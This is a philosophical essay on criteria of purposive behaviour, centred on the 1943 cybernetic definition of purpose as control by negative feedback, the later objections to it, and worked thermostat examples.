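# Feedback and Counterfactual Adaptation as Criteria of Purposive Behavior

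## What a criterion of purposive behavior has to settle

Purposive behavior, or goal-directed behavior, is behavior aimed at some outcome. People readily see it in one another and in animals, and fairly often in machines. A criterion of purposive behavior is a general rule for deciding when that description is correct. Engineers, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed such rules since 1943, when *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow) argued that some machines have purposes of their own. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) lists seven earlier characterizations of agents, meaning systems that act toward goals, and adds an eighth.

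A homing torpedo turns whenever its target ship turns, until it strikes the hull. A rock tumbles into a pipe, happens to be exactly the right size, and stops the water. The torpedo seems to aim at the ship, but nobody supposes that the rock aims at a dry pipe. Distinguishing the two cases requires a criterion. Success cannot be that criterion, because the rock succeeds completely, and a torpedo that runs out of fuel halfway was still heading for its target. Physics does not obviously provide one either, since the same mechanical laws govern both objects.

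### Why final causes fell into disrepute

The older answer relied on final causes. For Aristotle, a thing's final cause is the end for which it exists or happens, and philosophers call explanations that cite such ends teleological. The ancient physician Galen explained each part of the body by what it contributes to the whole, and his approach dominated anatomy until the seventeenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996).

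By then the method had critics. In *The New Organon* (1620), Francis Bacon complained that people who cannot find a further cause in nature fall back on final causes, which have more to do with human nature than with the universe. He wrote that the final cause "rather corrupts than advances the sciences", except where human action is concerned. This exception allows purposes in people but gives no rule for deciding whether a dog or a torpedo has them. Immanuel Kant later argued that human beings cannot help seeing living things as purposive, and that the purposes they see in nature are only apparent. If Kant was right, even a strong impression that something has a purpose is poor evidence that it does.

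Charles Darwin then showed how natural selection could fit organisms to their surroundings without a designer, though scholars still disagree on whether this removed teleology from biology or rescued it. Teleological explanations remained suspect either way. In 1988 the biologist Ernst Mayr identified four reasons: they seem to assume a special life force, to require causes that come after their effects, to conflict with mechanistic explanation for both of these reasons, and to attribute minds to things that have none. Other critics add that nobody can test them. The problem of backward causation arises, for example, when someone explains the torpedo's turn at 12:03 by its striking the ship at 12:05. Taken literally, this explanation means that a later event caused an earlier one.

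Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer) thought this reversal of cause and effect was the main reason the concept of purpose had been discredited. In their view, scientists were right to reject the reversal but wrong to reject purpose with it. They proposed studying an object through its inputs and outputs. An output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and an input is any outside event that modifies the object. They deliberately ignored what the object is made of and how its parts fit together, so an investigator can apply the method to a cat and a machine in the same way. A criterion stated in these terms doesn't require a life force, a mind, or effects that precede their causes, and an investigator can check by experiment whether an object meets it. Several later criteria go beyond present behavior to consider a system's history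 or what it would do in other circumstances, but they still require evidence rather than an onlooker's impression.

### Goals, policies and causal models

A goal is the outcome, or range of outcomes, at which behavior aims. It need not be represented in a mind. Rosenblueth and colleagues define it as a final condition in which the behaving object has a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. A torpedo reaches this condition when it touches the hull of a ship.

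A policy, or decision rule, maps what a system observes to what it does. Different policies can produce the same movement. For example, two mice are in a corridor with cheese at the right-hand end. One follows the rule "go right" and the other follows the rule "go toward the smell". They behave identically as long as the cheese stays on the right, so an observer who never moves it will not discover that their policies differ.

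A claim about what each mouse would do if the cheese were on the left is a counterfactual, a conditional statement about circumstances that usually did not arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the standard pattern: "If event c had not occurred, event e would not have occurred". A record of past behavior rarely settles such statements by itself, so an investigator needs an experiment or a model of how the system works.

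A causal model is a set of variables with equations or probabilities that specify how each variable depends on its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The gas level depends on the connection and the knob, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and the state of the meat depends on the flame and on whether there is any meat on the grill. Oxygen matters too, but the modeler leaves it out and assumes there is enough. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes. The gas level is a direct cause of the flame here, but it would not be if the modeler added the flow of gas through the burner as a step between them.

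To intervene on a variable is to set it from outside, overriding its usual causes and leaving the other dependencies alone. If the knob is on high and an experimenter forces the flame to low, the meat will be rare even though the gas level stays high. Intervening differs from observing. Falling air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings a storm, so someone who sees the needle drop has reason to expect rain, but someone who pushes it down does not. The push must also be independent of the weather. If the experimenter watches the air pressure and moves the needle to match, needle and storm will still vary together although neither causes the other. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a "surgical" change, one that can affect the outcome only through the variable in question. The definition doesn't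 require human action. A falling branch could intervene on the barometer, so a criterion that mentions interventions need not depend on an experimenter.

An intervention can also change how one variable depends on another, instead of setting a single variable's value. For example, icing the floor of a maze might make a mouse that steps left often slide right. Kenton and colleagues use changes of this kind to define agents, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

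### The cases

Six systems recur in the arguments over these definitions, some of them in several versions.

- A rock lies in a pipe and blocks the water.
- A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any point on the side.
- A thermostat turns a heater on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough.
- A torpedo detects a ship and steers toward it as the ship moves.
- A mouse chooses between left and right in a small maze that contains cheese.
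- A neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, has learned by trial and error to earn rewards in one environment, and its numbers no longer change.

### Three tests for a criterion

Any criterion has to include clear cases of purpose, such as a person reaching for a glass of water, and exclude clear cases without it, such as the rock in the pipe. It is easier to make a criterion too broad than too strict. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every system with inputs and outputs can be described as goal-directed. A rock on a slope can be said to have the goal of rolling down, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Such descriptions fit whatever the rock does, so they exclude nothing. A criterion that required deliberate planning, on the other hand, might be too strict. It might rule out the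 mouse, and would then describe something narrower than purpose.

The thermostat is less useful as a test because people disagree about it before they consider any theory. Finding it odd to classify a thermostat as purposive does not refute a criterion that does so. But a reader can reasonably demand an explanation of why the case is hard, and a verdict that follows from the same rule as the verdicts on the rock and the person. Using intuitions to judge a rule meant to replace them is somewhat circular, but this is tolerable as long as we test the rule on clear cases and then use it to decide the unclear ones.

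A criterion should also identify the goal, and correctly judging that a system is purposive may not be enough to do that. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, use the mouse as an example. They ask whether it wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and whether it would still go if it could claim the cheese now but eat it only later. More generally, they ask what distinguishes a system that pursues a goal described by a list of conditions from one that pursues the same goal with one more condition added.

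Experiments can answer part of this. Swapping the cheese for another piece tests whether the goal is "this piece" or "any cheese", and offering bread tests whether it is "any cheese" or "any food". Each experiment distinguishes between some descriptions of the goal but leaves finer distinctions unresolved. The same problem arises with the torpedo. If it steers by the sound of propellers, a noisy decoy will draw it off, and its goal then looks like the source of the noise, even if its designers meant it to hit ships. A criterion that only classifies the torpedo as purposive doesn't determine whether its goal is the ship or the noise.

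The remaining test is observer-independence, which requires that the verdict depend only on the system and not also on the person who studies it. Most of the dispute over the criteria concerns this test, and the disputants do not always mean the same thing by it. Douglas (2013), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, counts "objective" among the most used and worst defined terms in the philosophy of science.

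### Three senses of observer-independence

In the basic sense, a fact is observer-independent if it holds whether or not anyone attributes it. Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, gives force, mass and photosynthesis as examples, and contrasts them with features that depend on people for their existence. Photosynthesis occurred before there were people, whereas a banknote is worth twenty dollars only because people accept that it is.

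Another sense is that investigators who follow the same procedure get the same answer. Repeatability is a better name for this, because it and the basic sense can each hold without the other. Anyone who can read will report the same value for the banknote, even though that value depends on human acceptance. A lake contains a definite number of fish at noon, but two competent survey teams may still estimate it differently.

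The most demanding sense is frame-invariance, which requires the same answer in every reasonable frame. A frame is the set of choices an investigator makes before a test: which variables to include, where to draw the boundary around the system, and which alternatives to count. For example, one investigator may treat the thermostat as just the switch on the wall, while another includes the heater. The requirement covers only reasonable frames because one perverse choice of variables would otherwise defeat any criterion, but somebody then has to say which choices are perverse.

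Velocity shows how these senses differ, because it is real and repeatable but not frame-invariant. A suitcase on the rack of a moving train is at rest relative to the carriage and travels at 100 kilometers per hour relative to the platform. Its motion doesn't depend on anyone attributing it to the suitcase; a train with nobody aboard would hit a stalled car just as hard. Two people timing the train from the platform will also agree on its speed, within the accuracy of their watches. But "How fast is the suitcase moving?" has no answer that holds in every frame. Once the question specifies a frame, observers no longer disagree. The passenger, for example, accepts that the suitcase moves at 100 kilometers per hour relative to the platform.

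Showing that verdicts of purpose vary with the frame therefore does not show that purpose exists only because an observer attributes it. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, because it indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. Dependence on the model is enough to support that conclusion if "objective" means frame-invariant, but it is not enough by itself if "objective" means true whether or not anyone attributes it.

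However, the comparison has a weakness that favors the critics. Physics has a rule for converting velocities between frames. At everyday speeds, one subtracts the new frame's velocity from the object's velocity in the old frame. Abel and colleagues, who borrow the term "reference frame" for agency, offer no such rule. They have not yet defined their frames mathematically, and they leave open which principles should govern the choice of frame. Purpose might turn out to resemble velocity, or it might equally resemble a constellation, whose stars are real but whose figure depends on where the viewer stands and which stars the viewer decides to join.

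In their 1943 paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues describe purpose both as a matter of interpretation and as a fact about the organism. They count behavior as purposeful when it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", a phrase they admit is vague. A few lines later they insist that the purpose of a voluntary act is "not a matter of arbitrary interpretation but a physiological fact". To make the idea more precise, they turn to negative feedback, a form of control in which the gap between the present state and a reference state drives action that reduces the gap.

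## Purpose defined as control by negative feedback

The 1943 definition grew out of work on anti-aircraft fire during the Second World War. A shell could take 20 seconds to reach an airplane's height, and Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where the airplane would be by then. According to Najafi and Galison (2003), in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, the device never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead. The calculation had to include the reactions of the gunner and the gun, and Wiener (1948) recalls in *Cybernetics* that this work convinced both men that feedback was important in voluntary action.

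### A classification of behavior

Rosenblueth and colleagues define behavior as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. A falling brick and a hunting cat both behave in this sense. They admit that so broad a term is useless until it is subdivided, so they introduce a series of either-or distinctions, which an investigator is supposed to apply by observing the entity from outside.

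They first classify behavior by its source of energy. Behavior is active if the object supplies the energy of its output. It is passive if the energy comes from the immediate input, as when someone throws a stone, or stays outside the object, as with a soaring bird. Stored energy counts as the object's own, so a clock wound yesterday is active today. The rock in the pipe and the marble in the bowl are passive, so both are excluded, since they look for purpose only in active behavior. (One could object that whoever lifted the marble to the rim stored energy in it, much like winding a clock. Calling the marble passive assumes that gravity is outside it.) Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener revised the scheme in 1950 to allow passive purposeful behavior, such as the movement of a compass.

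"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behavior into purposeful and purposeless, and gives three counterexamples to the common claim that all machines are purposeful. Designers make a roulette wheel so that its behavior will have no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement isn't directed toward any final condition; the hands pass through noon and keep going. A gun can serve a definite purpose, but it can also fire at random, so reaching a goal is not intrinsic to how it works. The paper calls a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful. This separates the purpose that a maker or user has for a thing from the purposiveness of the thing's own behavior.

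The paper divides purposeful behavior further by whether signals from the goal modify it while it is under way. If they do, it is called feedback, or teleological, behavior. Feedback behavior may or may not involve prediction. An amoeba merely follows the source that attracts it, whereas a cat runs toward where the mouse is going to be. The cat's pursuit is first-order prediction because it involves only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, since the thrower also has to foresee the stone's path, and shooting with a bow is of a higher order still. Prediction also depends on the senses; according to the paper, a bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because smell gives it information about space but not about time.

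"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" does not present these divisions as the only possible ones. It acknowledges that each "singles out arbitrarily one feature" and that one could equally sort behavior by whether output is proportional to input. It uses this scheme partly because the scheme draws attention to purpose. This arbitrariness weakens the scheme less than it may seem to, because choosing a feature to sort by does not change which behaviors have it, just as sorting stones by weight rather than color does not change what they weigh.

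### How negative feedback works

Engineers in 1943 used "feedback" in two senses. In the broad sense, some of a machine's output energy returns to it as input, as in certain electrical amplifiers. The feedback in these amplifiers is positive, meaning that the returning signal adds to the original one. In a thermostat with its heater wired backwards, positive feedback would drive the room ever further from the set temperature. Rosenblueth and colleagues adopt the narrower sense, negative feedback, in which the error, or gap between the object's state and its goal, controls what the object does next, and the response opposes that error.

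A small calculation shows what this achieves. Suppose that an unheated room is as cold as the air outside, and that heating raises its temperature by *u* degrees. If *d* is the outdoor temperature and *y* the room's temperature, then

*y* = *d* + *u*.

Many household thermostats only switch the heat on and off, but the arithmetic is simpler if this one varies the heat in proportion to the gap between the room and a setting of 20 degrees:

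*u* = *K*(20 − *y*).

*K*, which engineers call the gain, is the number of degrees of heating for each degree of gap. Suppose *K* is 9. When it is 10 degrees outdoors, the room settles at 19, where the gap is 1 degree and the heater adds 9. When it is 0 degrees outdoors, the room settles at 18, where the gap is 2 degrees and the heater adds 18. A 10-degree drop outdoors therefore cools the room by only 1 degree. If the heater had stayed at its earlier output of 9, the room would have dropped from 19 degrees to 9.

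Putting the second equation into the first gives the general result:

*y* = (*d* + 20*K*) / (1 + *K*).

Any lasting change in the outdoor temperature therefore changes the room temperature by 1/(1 + *K*) as much, which here is a tenth. VisSim's *Proportional action analysed* derives the same factor for processes that approach their final state gradually, where *K* includes the gain of the process itself. When it is colder than 20 degrees outdoors, the room never quite reaches 20, because at 20 the gap would be zero and the heater would add no heat. Raising *K* to 99 would bring the two room temperatures up to 19.9 and 19.8.

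Feedback also compensates for faults in the device. If the heater loses a third of its power, *K* falls from 9 to 6, and with 10 degrees outdoors the room settles at about 18.6 instead of 19. Without feedback, the same loss would mean that the heater added 6 degrees instead of 9, and the room would cool to 16. According to Wiener, the main advantage of feedback is that performance depends less on the load and on the condition of the motor. The thermostat has no sensor outdoors or in the burner. It responds only to the gap, so the same rule works for a cold night, an open window or a weak flame. This is much of why feedback looks like purpose, since a person trying to keep a room warm would also turn up the heat without first finding out why it had cooled.

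### When corrections come too late

If the heating in each hour depends instead on the temperature an hour earlier, with *K* still at 9 and 10 degrees outdoors, an undisturbed room stays at 19. Suppose someone briefly opens a window and the temperature drops to 18.9. In the following hours it goes to 19.9, then 10.9, then 91.9. Each swing is nine times as large as the one before, because each correction responds to an error that has since changed sign. A real heater would reach its maximum and then swing between full heat and none.

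Wiener shows that a loop with a pure delay, like this one, is stable only if its gain stays below 1, and a gain below 1 cuts a lasting disturbance by less than half. In a room that warms gradually, without the delay, the loop is stable at any gain. Most practical systems fall between these extremes, so an engineer has to trade accuracy against stability. Zywno, in *Introduction to Control Systems*, lists both a small remaining error and stronger oscillations as consequences of high gain. A loop is badly damped if its oscillations die out slowly or not at all.

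Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers toward a moving light. It overshoots, receives an even stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further on the other side, and eventually misses the light. They explain that the feedback has become positive at that frequency of oscillation, because the correction arrives after the machine has swung across and pushes it further in the direction it is moving. They compare this with the behavior of patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Such a patient shows no obvious disorder at rest, but when asked to carry a glass of water from a table to the mouth, the patient makes larger and larger swings as the glass gets closer, and the water spills.

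Wiener writes that he and Bigelow suspected that voluntary movement works by feedback, and predicted that excessive feedback would then produce a recognizable illness. They asked Rosenblueth whether a patient trying to pick up a pencil ever overshoots and goes into uncontrollable oscillation, and he immediately named purpose tremor. Wiener also describes the opposite failure, in which the feedback signal is lost. Late syphilis can destroy the nerves that carry signals about the position of the legs. Such a patient has sound muscles but walks with eyes fixed on the ground and falls over when blindfolded.

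The authors suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Later research supports their account of the tremor better than their account of the cerebellum. Zimmet, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control that can be leveraged to improve*, had 11 patients and 11 healthy people follow an unpredictable dot with an arm movement. The patients corrected as strongly as the healthy people but lagged further behind. The best explanation was that healthy people predict the results of their own movements and the patients had lost this ability. Cao, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia*, measured a feedback delay of 144 milliseconds in 17 patients, against 123 in 18 healthy people. Unlike the earlier study, they also found weaker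 corrections in the patients. When they simulated patients with corrections of normal strength, tracking became slightly worse, so the weakness may be a way of staying stable despite the delay, the same trade-off as in the thermostat. The cerebellum now seems to contribute prediction more than control of feedback, though prediction is one way to keep a delayed feedback loop steady.

The tremor also shows why the 1943 definition should be read as requiring only that the error *control* the behavior, not that the behavior *reduce* the error. The patient is still trying to drink, even while each correction widens the gap. If purposive behavior had to reduce the error, this patient would have no purpose, and success would again be the criterion. An investigator can check from outside whether the error controls the behavior. Cao and colleagues' patients followed the slow components of the target's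 motion well, so slowing the target would reveal an aim that the tremor hides.

### Interpretation and physiological fact

Rosenblueth and colleagues claim that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, and they base this on the example of drinking a glass of water. People who decide to drink choose to bring the glass to the mouth. They do not choose which muscles will contract, or in what order, and most could not name them. Rosenblueth and colleagues add that physiologists who stimulate the motor regions of the brain have failed to reproduce voluntary action. They suggest that this is because the electrode triggers the pathways that lead to the muscles but does not trigger a purpose.

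This argument fits badly with the rest of the paper. It relies on what people are aware of choosing and on pathways inside the brain, whereas the paper's method disregards inner organization. It also cannot be extended to a torpedo, which performs no voluntary acts. On a charitable reading, voluntary action shows that the concept of purpose is worth keeping, and "may be interpreted" describes how an investigator recognizes purpose from outside. Behavior could then be purposeful without anyone interpreting it, just as a person can have a disease that no doctor has diagnosed. But the paper also defines purposeless behavior as behavior that "is not interpreted as directed to a goal". Taken literally, this makes the classification depend on whether anyone has interpreted the behavior.

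The stricter definition at the end of the paper does not entirely remove the problem, because it still depends on interpretation. It defines teleological behavior as behavior controlled by the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". The thermostat's rule, 9(20 − *y*), can also be written as 9 + 9(19 − *y*), which gives the same heat at every temperature. In the first form, the device aims at 20 degrees and supplies no heat when it gets there. In the second, it aims at 19 and supplies a constant 9 degrees of heating on top of its corrections. No record of inputs and outputs could favor one description over the other. Finding a dial marked 20 inside the device might, but the paper's method rules out looking inside.

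However, only the exact goal is in doubt. Under both descriptions, the device regulates the room's temperature, the gain is 9, and feedback reduces the effect of a lasting disturbance to a tenth. The presence of negative feedback can therefore be a fact about the system even when the precise reference state is partly a choice of description.

### The snake and the missing feedback

It is also unclear how much purposive behavior the definition is meant to cover. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" states that all purposeful behavior "may be considered to require negative feed-back", because an object needs some signal from the goal at some time to reach it. But the next lines describe purposeful behavior without feedback. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for nerve impulses to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles in time to alter the movement.

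Nahas suggests that the authors use "feedback" in two senses. A signal from the frog sets off the strike, so the goal directs it in a loose sense, but only continuous correction counts as feedback in the strict sense. This is probably what they meant, but it saves the general claim by weakening it. Negative feedback was distinguished by its correction of errors, and a signal that only starts a movement does not correct any.

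Their other example is harder to defend. They say a machine may be set to run into a shining object even though it is insensitive to light. This machine never receives a signal from the goal, so whoever set it must have done the aiming. It is difficult to see why it counts as purposeful when the gun, which is also aimed by somebody, does not. Their classification of stone-throwing as feedback behavior raises a similar doubt, because nothing can correct the stone's path once it has left the hand.

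The snake can miss and strike again, so its behavior over a minute can reasonably be described as under feedback even though each strike is not. This description would bring the snake back under the general rule, but whether its behavior is under feedback would then depend on how much time an investigator counts as one piece of behavior.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls its own definition of purposeful behavior "operationally largely meaningless", meaning that it gives no procedure for settling a case, but retains the concept as useful. The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the definition in 1950 for ruling nothing out. The paper claims precision only for "teleological" behavior, which it makes synonymous with behavior controlled by negative feedback. It therefore defines only one kind of purposive behavior with any exactness. Using feedback as a criterion for purpose in general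 requires the further claim that all purposive behavior involves feedback, and the paper's own example of the snake contradicts that claim.

### Purpose without backward causation

Within those limits, the definition solves the problem that had discredited final causes. The torpedo turns at 12:03 because its sensors registered the ship off to one side a moment earlier. The collision at 12:05 has no part in this explanation, which would be the same if the ship sank at 12:04 or the torpedo ran out of fuel. The goal is only the state from which the mechanism measures its error, and that state need never come about. Purpose is therefore compatible with determinism. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" states that teleology is the opposite of non-teleology, and that systems of both kinds can be deterministic.

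They also make a stronger claim, that purposefulness is "quite independent of causality, initial or final". Nahas finds this very odd. He considers several readings and thinks the most likely is that the authors reserve talk of causes for the study of an object's inner workings, and talk of purpose for the study of its behavior. The definition doesn't need the claim, because a feedback loop consists of ordinary causes, each of which precedes its effect. When a room cools, for example, the sensor responds, the heater comes on, and the room warms.

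The other gain is in scope, because the broad classes of behavior are the same in organisms and machines. Organisms consist largely of proteins and other colloids, and machines of metal. Rosenblueth and colleagues expected a study of their inner workings to find deep differences, but knew of no qualitative difference that would require separate methods. Engineers had used feedback since the steam-engine governors of the nineteenth century. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the new step was to generalize it as far as it would go, from such devices to animals and human intentions. Najafi and Galison give the example of a torpedo that follows a boat, which is classified the same way whether a small man inside is steering it or it is probing magnetic fields.

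## Objections to the feedback definition and the replies

This wide scope also drew the first criticism. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, argued that the definition counts too much as purposive, and later philosophers argued that it also excludes some purposive behavior. The first objection is to the claim that negative feedback is sufficient for purposive behavior, and refuting that claim requires an example of something that has feedback but no purpose. The second is to the claim that feedback is necessary, and refuting it requires an example of a purposive action that no feedback controls.

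### Feedback without purpose

Taylor's smallest objection is to the word "behavior". If it covers any change of an object relative to its surroundings, a static object behaves whenever other things move around it, as a parked car does when traffic passes. This hardly weakens the feedback definition, because Rosenblueth and colleagues knew that the class was too wide to be useful, and their further requirement that the object itself power the behavior excludes the parked car.

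Taylor's doubt about goals is harder to dismiss. He suspected that nobody can identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. The 1943 paper describes a goal as a final condition in which an object has a definite relation to something else, but almost any process that stops will end in such a condition. For example, a clock that runs down at ten past four leaves its hands in a definite relation to the dial. If an investigator may call whatever results the goal, then the clock's goal was to stop at ten past four.

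Feedback ought to exclude the clock, because the gap between the present time and ten past four has no effect on how the hands move. But other things without any apparent purpose do fit the formula. In Taylor's paraphrase, negative feedback controls an object when the effects of its behavior act back on it, indirectly, to oppose whatever it is doing. A droplet of fog falling through still air meets this description, since the faster it falls, the more the air resists. Its speed *v* grows at the rate

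*g* − *kv*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *k* is larger the more the air resists. Let *v*\* stand for *g*/*k*, the speed at which the droplet stops accelerating. The same rate is then

*k*(*v*\* − *v*).

This has the form of the thermostat's rule, with *k* as the gain and *v*\* as the setting. The gap between the present speed and *v*\* drives a change that reduces it, yet nobody thinks the droplet is trying to fall at *v*\*. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum returning to rest. People easily see that only the woodpecker has a goal, though both tend toward an easily identified state. Bedau calls the difficulty of explaining this difference the equilibrium problem.

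One reply is that gravity supplies the energy, so the droplet and the pendulum are passive and the definition doesn't apply to them. Rosenblueth and Wiener gave up this defense in 1950, when they accepted that passive behavior, such as a compass needle's, can be purposeful. A better reply is that a thermostat has separate parts that register the temperature, hold the setting and supply heat, and someone can change the setting without changing the gain. Nothing in the droplet holds *v*\*, which is just the speed at which resistance balances weight. Requiring a separate sensor and a separate setting would therefore exclude the droplet and keep the thermostat. However, an investigator would have to open the device to check for these parts, which the 1943 method rules out.

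Even the stricter requirement admits some simple machines. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback control, describes the tank of a flush toilet, where a float opens a valve when the water is low and closes it when the water has risen. Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria, used a similar arrangement in a water clock in the third century BC. In 1927 the engineer Harold Black found how to steady telephone amplifiers with feedback. Vacuum tubes in an undersea cable weaken with age and may have to work for twenty years without maintenance, so Black built in far more amplification than the signal needed and used feedback to cancel most of it. The amplification that remained hardly varied as the tubes aged. Such an amplifier is no worse a candidate for purpose than the thermostat, though few people would say it has a purpose of its own. A defender of the definition can accept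 all these devices as purposive, odd as that sounds, because the verdict follows from the same rule as the verdict on the torpedo.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) defend treating machines and people alike. In a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, they imagine a car following a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They ask what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behavior if mechanical sense organs and controls, rather than a human driver, guided the car.

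The example works well against anyone who attributes a purpose to the first car but not to the second merely because the second has no driver. It is less useful against Taylor because it starts with a car whose purpose is already "clear", so it cannot help with cases where the purpose is in doubt. A driver might instead be chasing the man to return his wallet and plan to brake at the last moment. Until he braked, his car would follow the same path as the murderous driver's, so an analysis based only on the path would give both drivers the same purpose.

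Taylor conceded in a rejoinder that the reply had clarified the position, and that he should have said what he took purpose to be. He then proposed that behavior is purposive if the agent desires some future state of affairs and believes that the behavior will help bring it about. He took the idea from Ducasse's *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*. Neither the desire nor the belief has to be conscious. When a chair collapses under a man, we can say he believed it would hold him, even if he never gave the chair a thought.

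That concession makes it harder to exclude machines. The evidence for the man's belief is that he put his full weight on the chair. If a belief can consist in acting as though something were so, then the automatic car, which turns left when the man runs left, seems to believe that he is on the left. Taylor could answer that the car lacks something that even unconscious beliefs require, but he would then have to say what it is. His account distinguishes the two drivers, which the feedback definition does not, but it doesn't show that the automatic car lacks a purpose.

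Feedback is not sufficient for purposive behavior if any process that fits the equation counts as feedback, because the droplet fits it. If feedback also requires a separate sensor and setting, the remaining disputed cases are machines that people already disagreed about before anyone proposed a definition.

### Purpose without feedback

The striking snake already counts against the claim that feedback is necessary. Rosenblueth and colleagues could reply that the snake's behavior does involve feedback over a longer period, since a snake that misses may strike again. Lengthening the period doesn't help with a woman who writes a will so that her niece will inherit the house. Feedback controls the writing, because she checks the wording as she goes, but she will be dead when her niece inherits, so no signal from the inheritance can ever reach her. One could say that her goal was only to produce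 a valid document, but she would have torn it up on learning that it left the house to somebody else.

There are machines of this kind too. In the earlier example, heating by *u* degrees brought a room to *d* + *u*, where *d* is the temperature outdoors. Suppose that the heater has a thermometer outside the house and none in the room, and that it follows the rule

*u* = 20 − *d*.

The room then stays at exactly 20 degrees in all weathers, which the earlier thermostat could not achieve. Engineers call this feedforward control, because the device responds to the disturbance without waiting for its effect. It is more fragile than feedback. If the heater loses a third of its power on a 10-degree day, the room drops to about 16.7 degrees and the device does not correct for it, whereas the thermostat would have held 18.6. The device also would not correct for an open window. But if keeping a room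 warm through changing weather is purposive when a thermostat does it, it is hard to see why it is not purposive when a device does it by measuring the temperature outdoors instead of indoors.

A defender could reply that someone had to measure the house to find the right rule, and correct the rule when the room came out too hot or too cold. Likewise, the snake's ancestors left more descendants if their strikes landed. Every purposive action that runs without correction may well have a history of this kind. But then the feedback occurred during installation or natural selection, and requiring feedback in a behavior's history is different from requiring that feedback control the behavior itself. The 1943 definition makes the second requirement, which fails as a necessary condition for purposive behavior.

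A weaker objection is that people can have purposes they are not acting on. Someone lying in bed at six may intend to get up at seven. This person has a purpose, but there is no output for a feedback loop to correct. Nor, as Taylor observed during the debate, do people have to watch their own behavior to know what their purposes are. However, a criterion of purposive behavior does not have to cover purposes that have not yet produced behavior. The example does show that the definition cannot serve as a general theory of intentions, and that observed behavior is not the only evidence of a purpose.

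### Searching for what is not there

Rosenblueth and colleagues (1943) wrote that to attain a goal, "some signals from the goal are necessary at some time". Scheffler (1959), in *Thoughts on Teleology*, objected that people also look for things that do not exist. A prospector may spend a summer panning a stream that contains no gold. Since there is no gold to send signals, the search would not be purposive on the 1943 account, although it plainly is.

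The obvious reply is that the reference state lies inside the system. This is true even of the thermostat. Its signals come from the room, and none comes from "20 degrees", a temperature the room may never have had and may never reach. A car's cruise control, an example in *The Things We Do*, works the same way. The driver presses a button at 65 miles an hour, and that speed becomes the system's goal. On a steep hill the car may be unable to reach 65, but the engine keeps working to reduce the shortfall. The loop needs a stored value and a measurement of the present state, and neither requires the goal state to exist anywhere.

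Experience gives the reply some support in the case of human searches. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* uses the example of finding misplaced car keys. Past experience guides us, not a future event. We check the coat and then the kitchen table because of what we remember, and we would check the same places if the keys were at the bottom of a lake.

But a search differs from regulation in having no measured error to correct, which matters to a definition based on feedback. Cruise control set to 65 miles an hour always has a measured difference between the car's speed and 65. A torpedo circling in an empty sea has no bearing to a ship, and so no angle to correct. Feedback holds its depth and turning circle, but neither is the object of the search. One could describe the search as an on-off loop, in which the signal "nothing detected" keeps the torpedo circling and a detection ends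 the search. This is a simple form of feedback, like that of a household thermostat that only switches on and off. It explains why the search continues and when it stops, but not why the torpedo searches one place rather than another. In the prospector's case, the choice of stream is much of what makes the search intelligent.

The on-off description also changes the goal. The torpedo's search ends when its detector gives a certain reading, which a decoy can produce. The prospector wants more than the experience of finding gold. Fool's gold might stop the search for a while, but the prospector would resume it after an acid test showed the mistake. To say that the prospector seeks gold, the defender needs an inner state that represents gold, even when there is no gold to find.

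Some philosophers have proposed that goal-directed systems contain representations of their goals. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, objects that it is difficult to see how simple goal-directed systems could literally have them. Ward (2026) may offer a less demanding criterion. On Ward's account, a directive state, one that shapes what a system does, is a representation when it helps explain how the system achieves a particular outcome although internal or external conditions vary. A thermostat's setting might qualify, since it helps explain why the room stays near 20 degrees in different weather. The prospector's case is less straightforward because the outcome to be explained never occurs. Presumably one would have to appeal to other occasions on which the same inner state did lead someone to gold.

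An older definition avoids the problem. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), Perry provisionally defined purpose as the determination of an action by its agreement with the agent's expectation. Expectations can be false, so a purpose can concern gold that does not exist. But "expectation" is one of the mental terms that the feedback definition was supposed to replace. Taylor noted in his rejoinder that Perry's paper also reviews a thesis virtually identical to that of Rosenblueth and Wiener, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among the examples.

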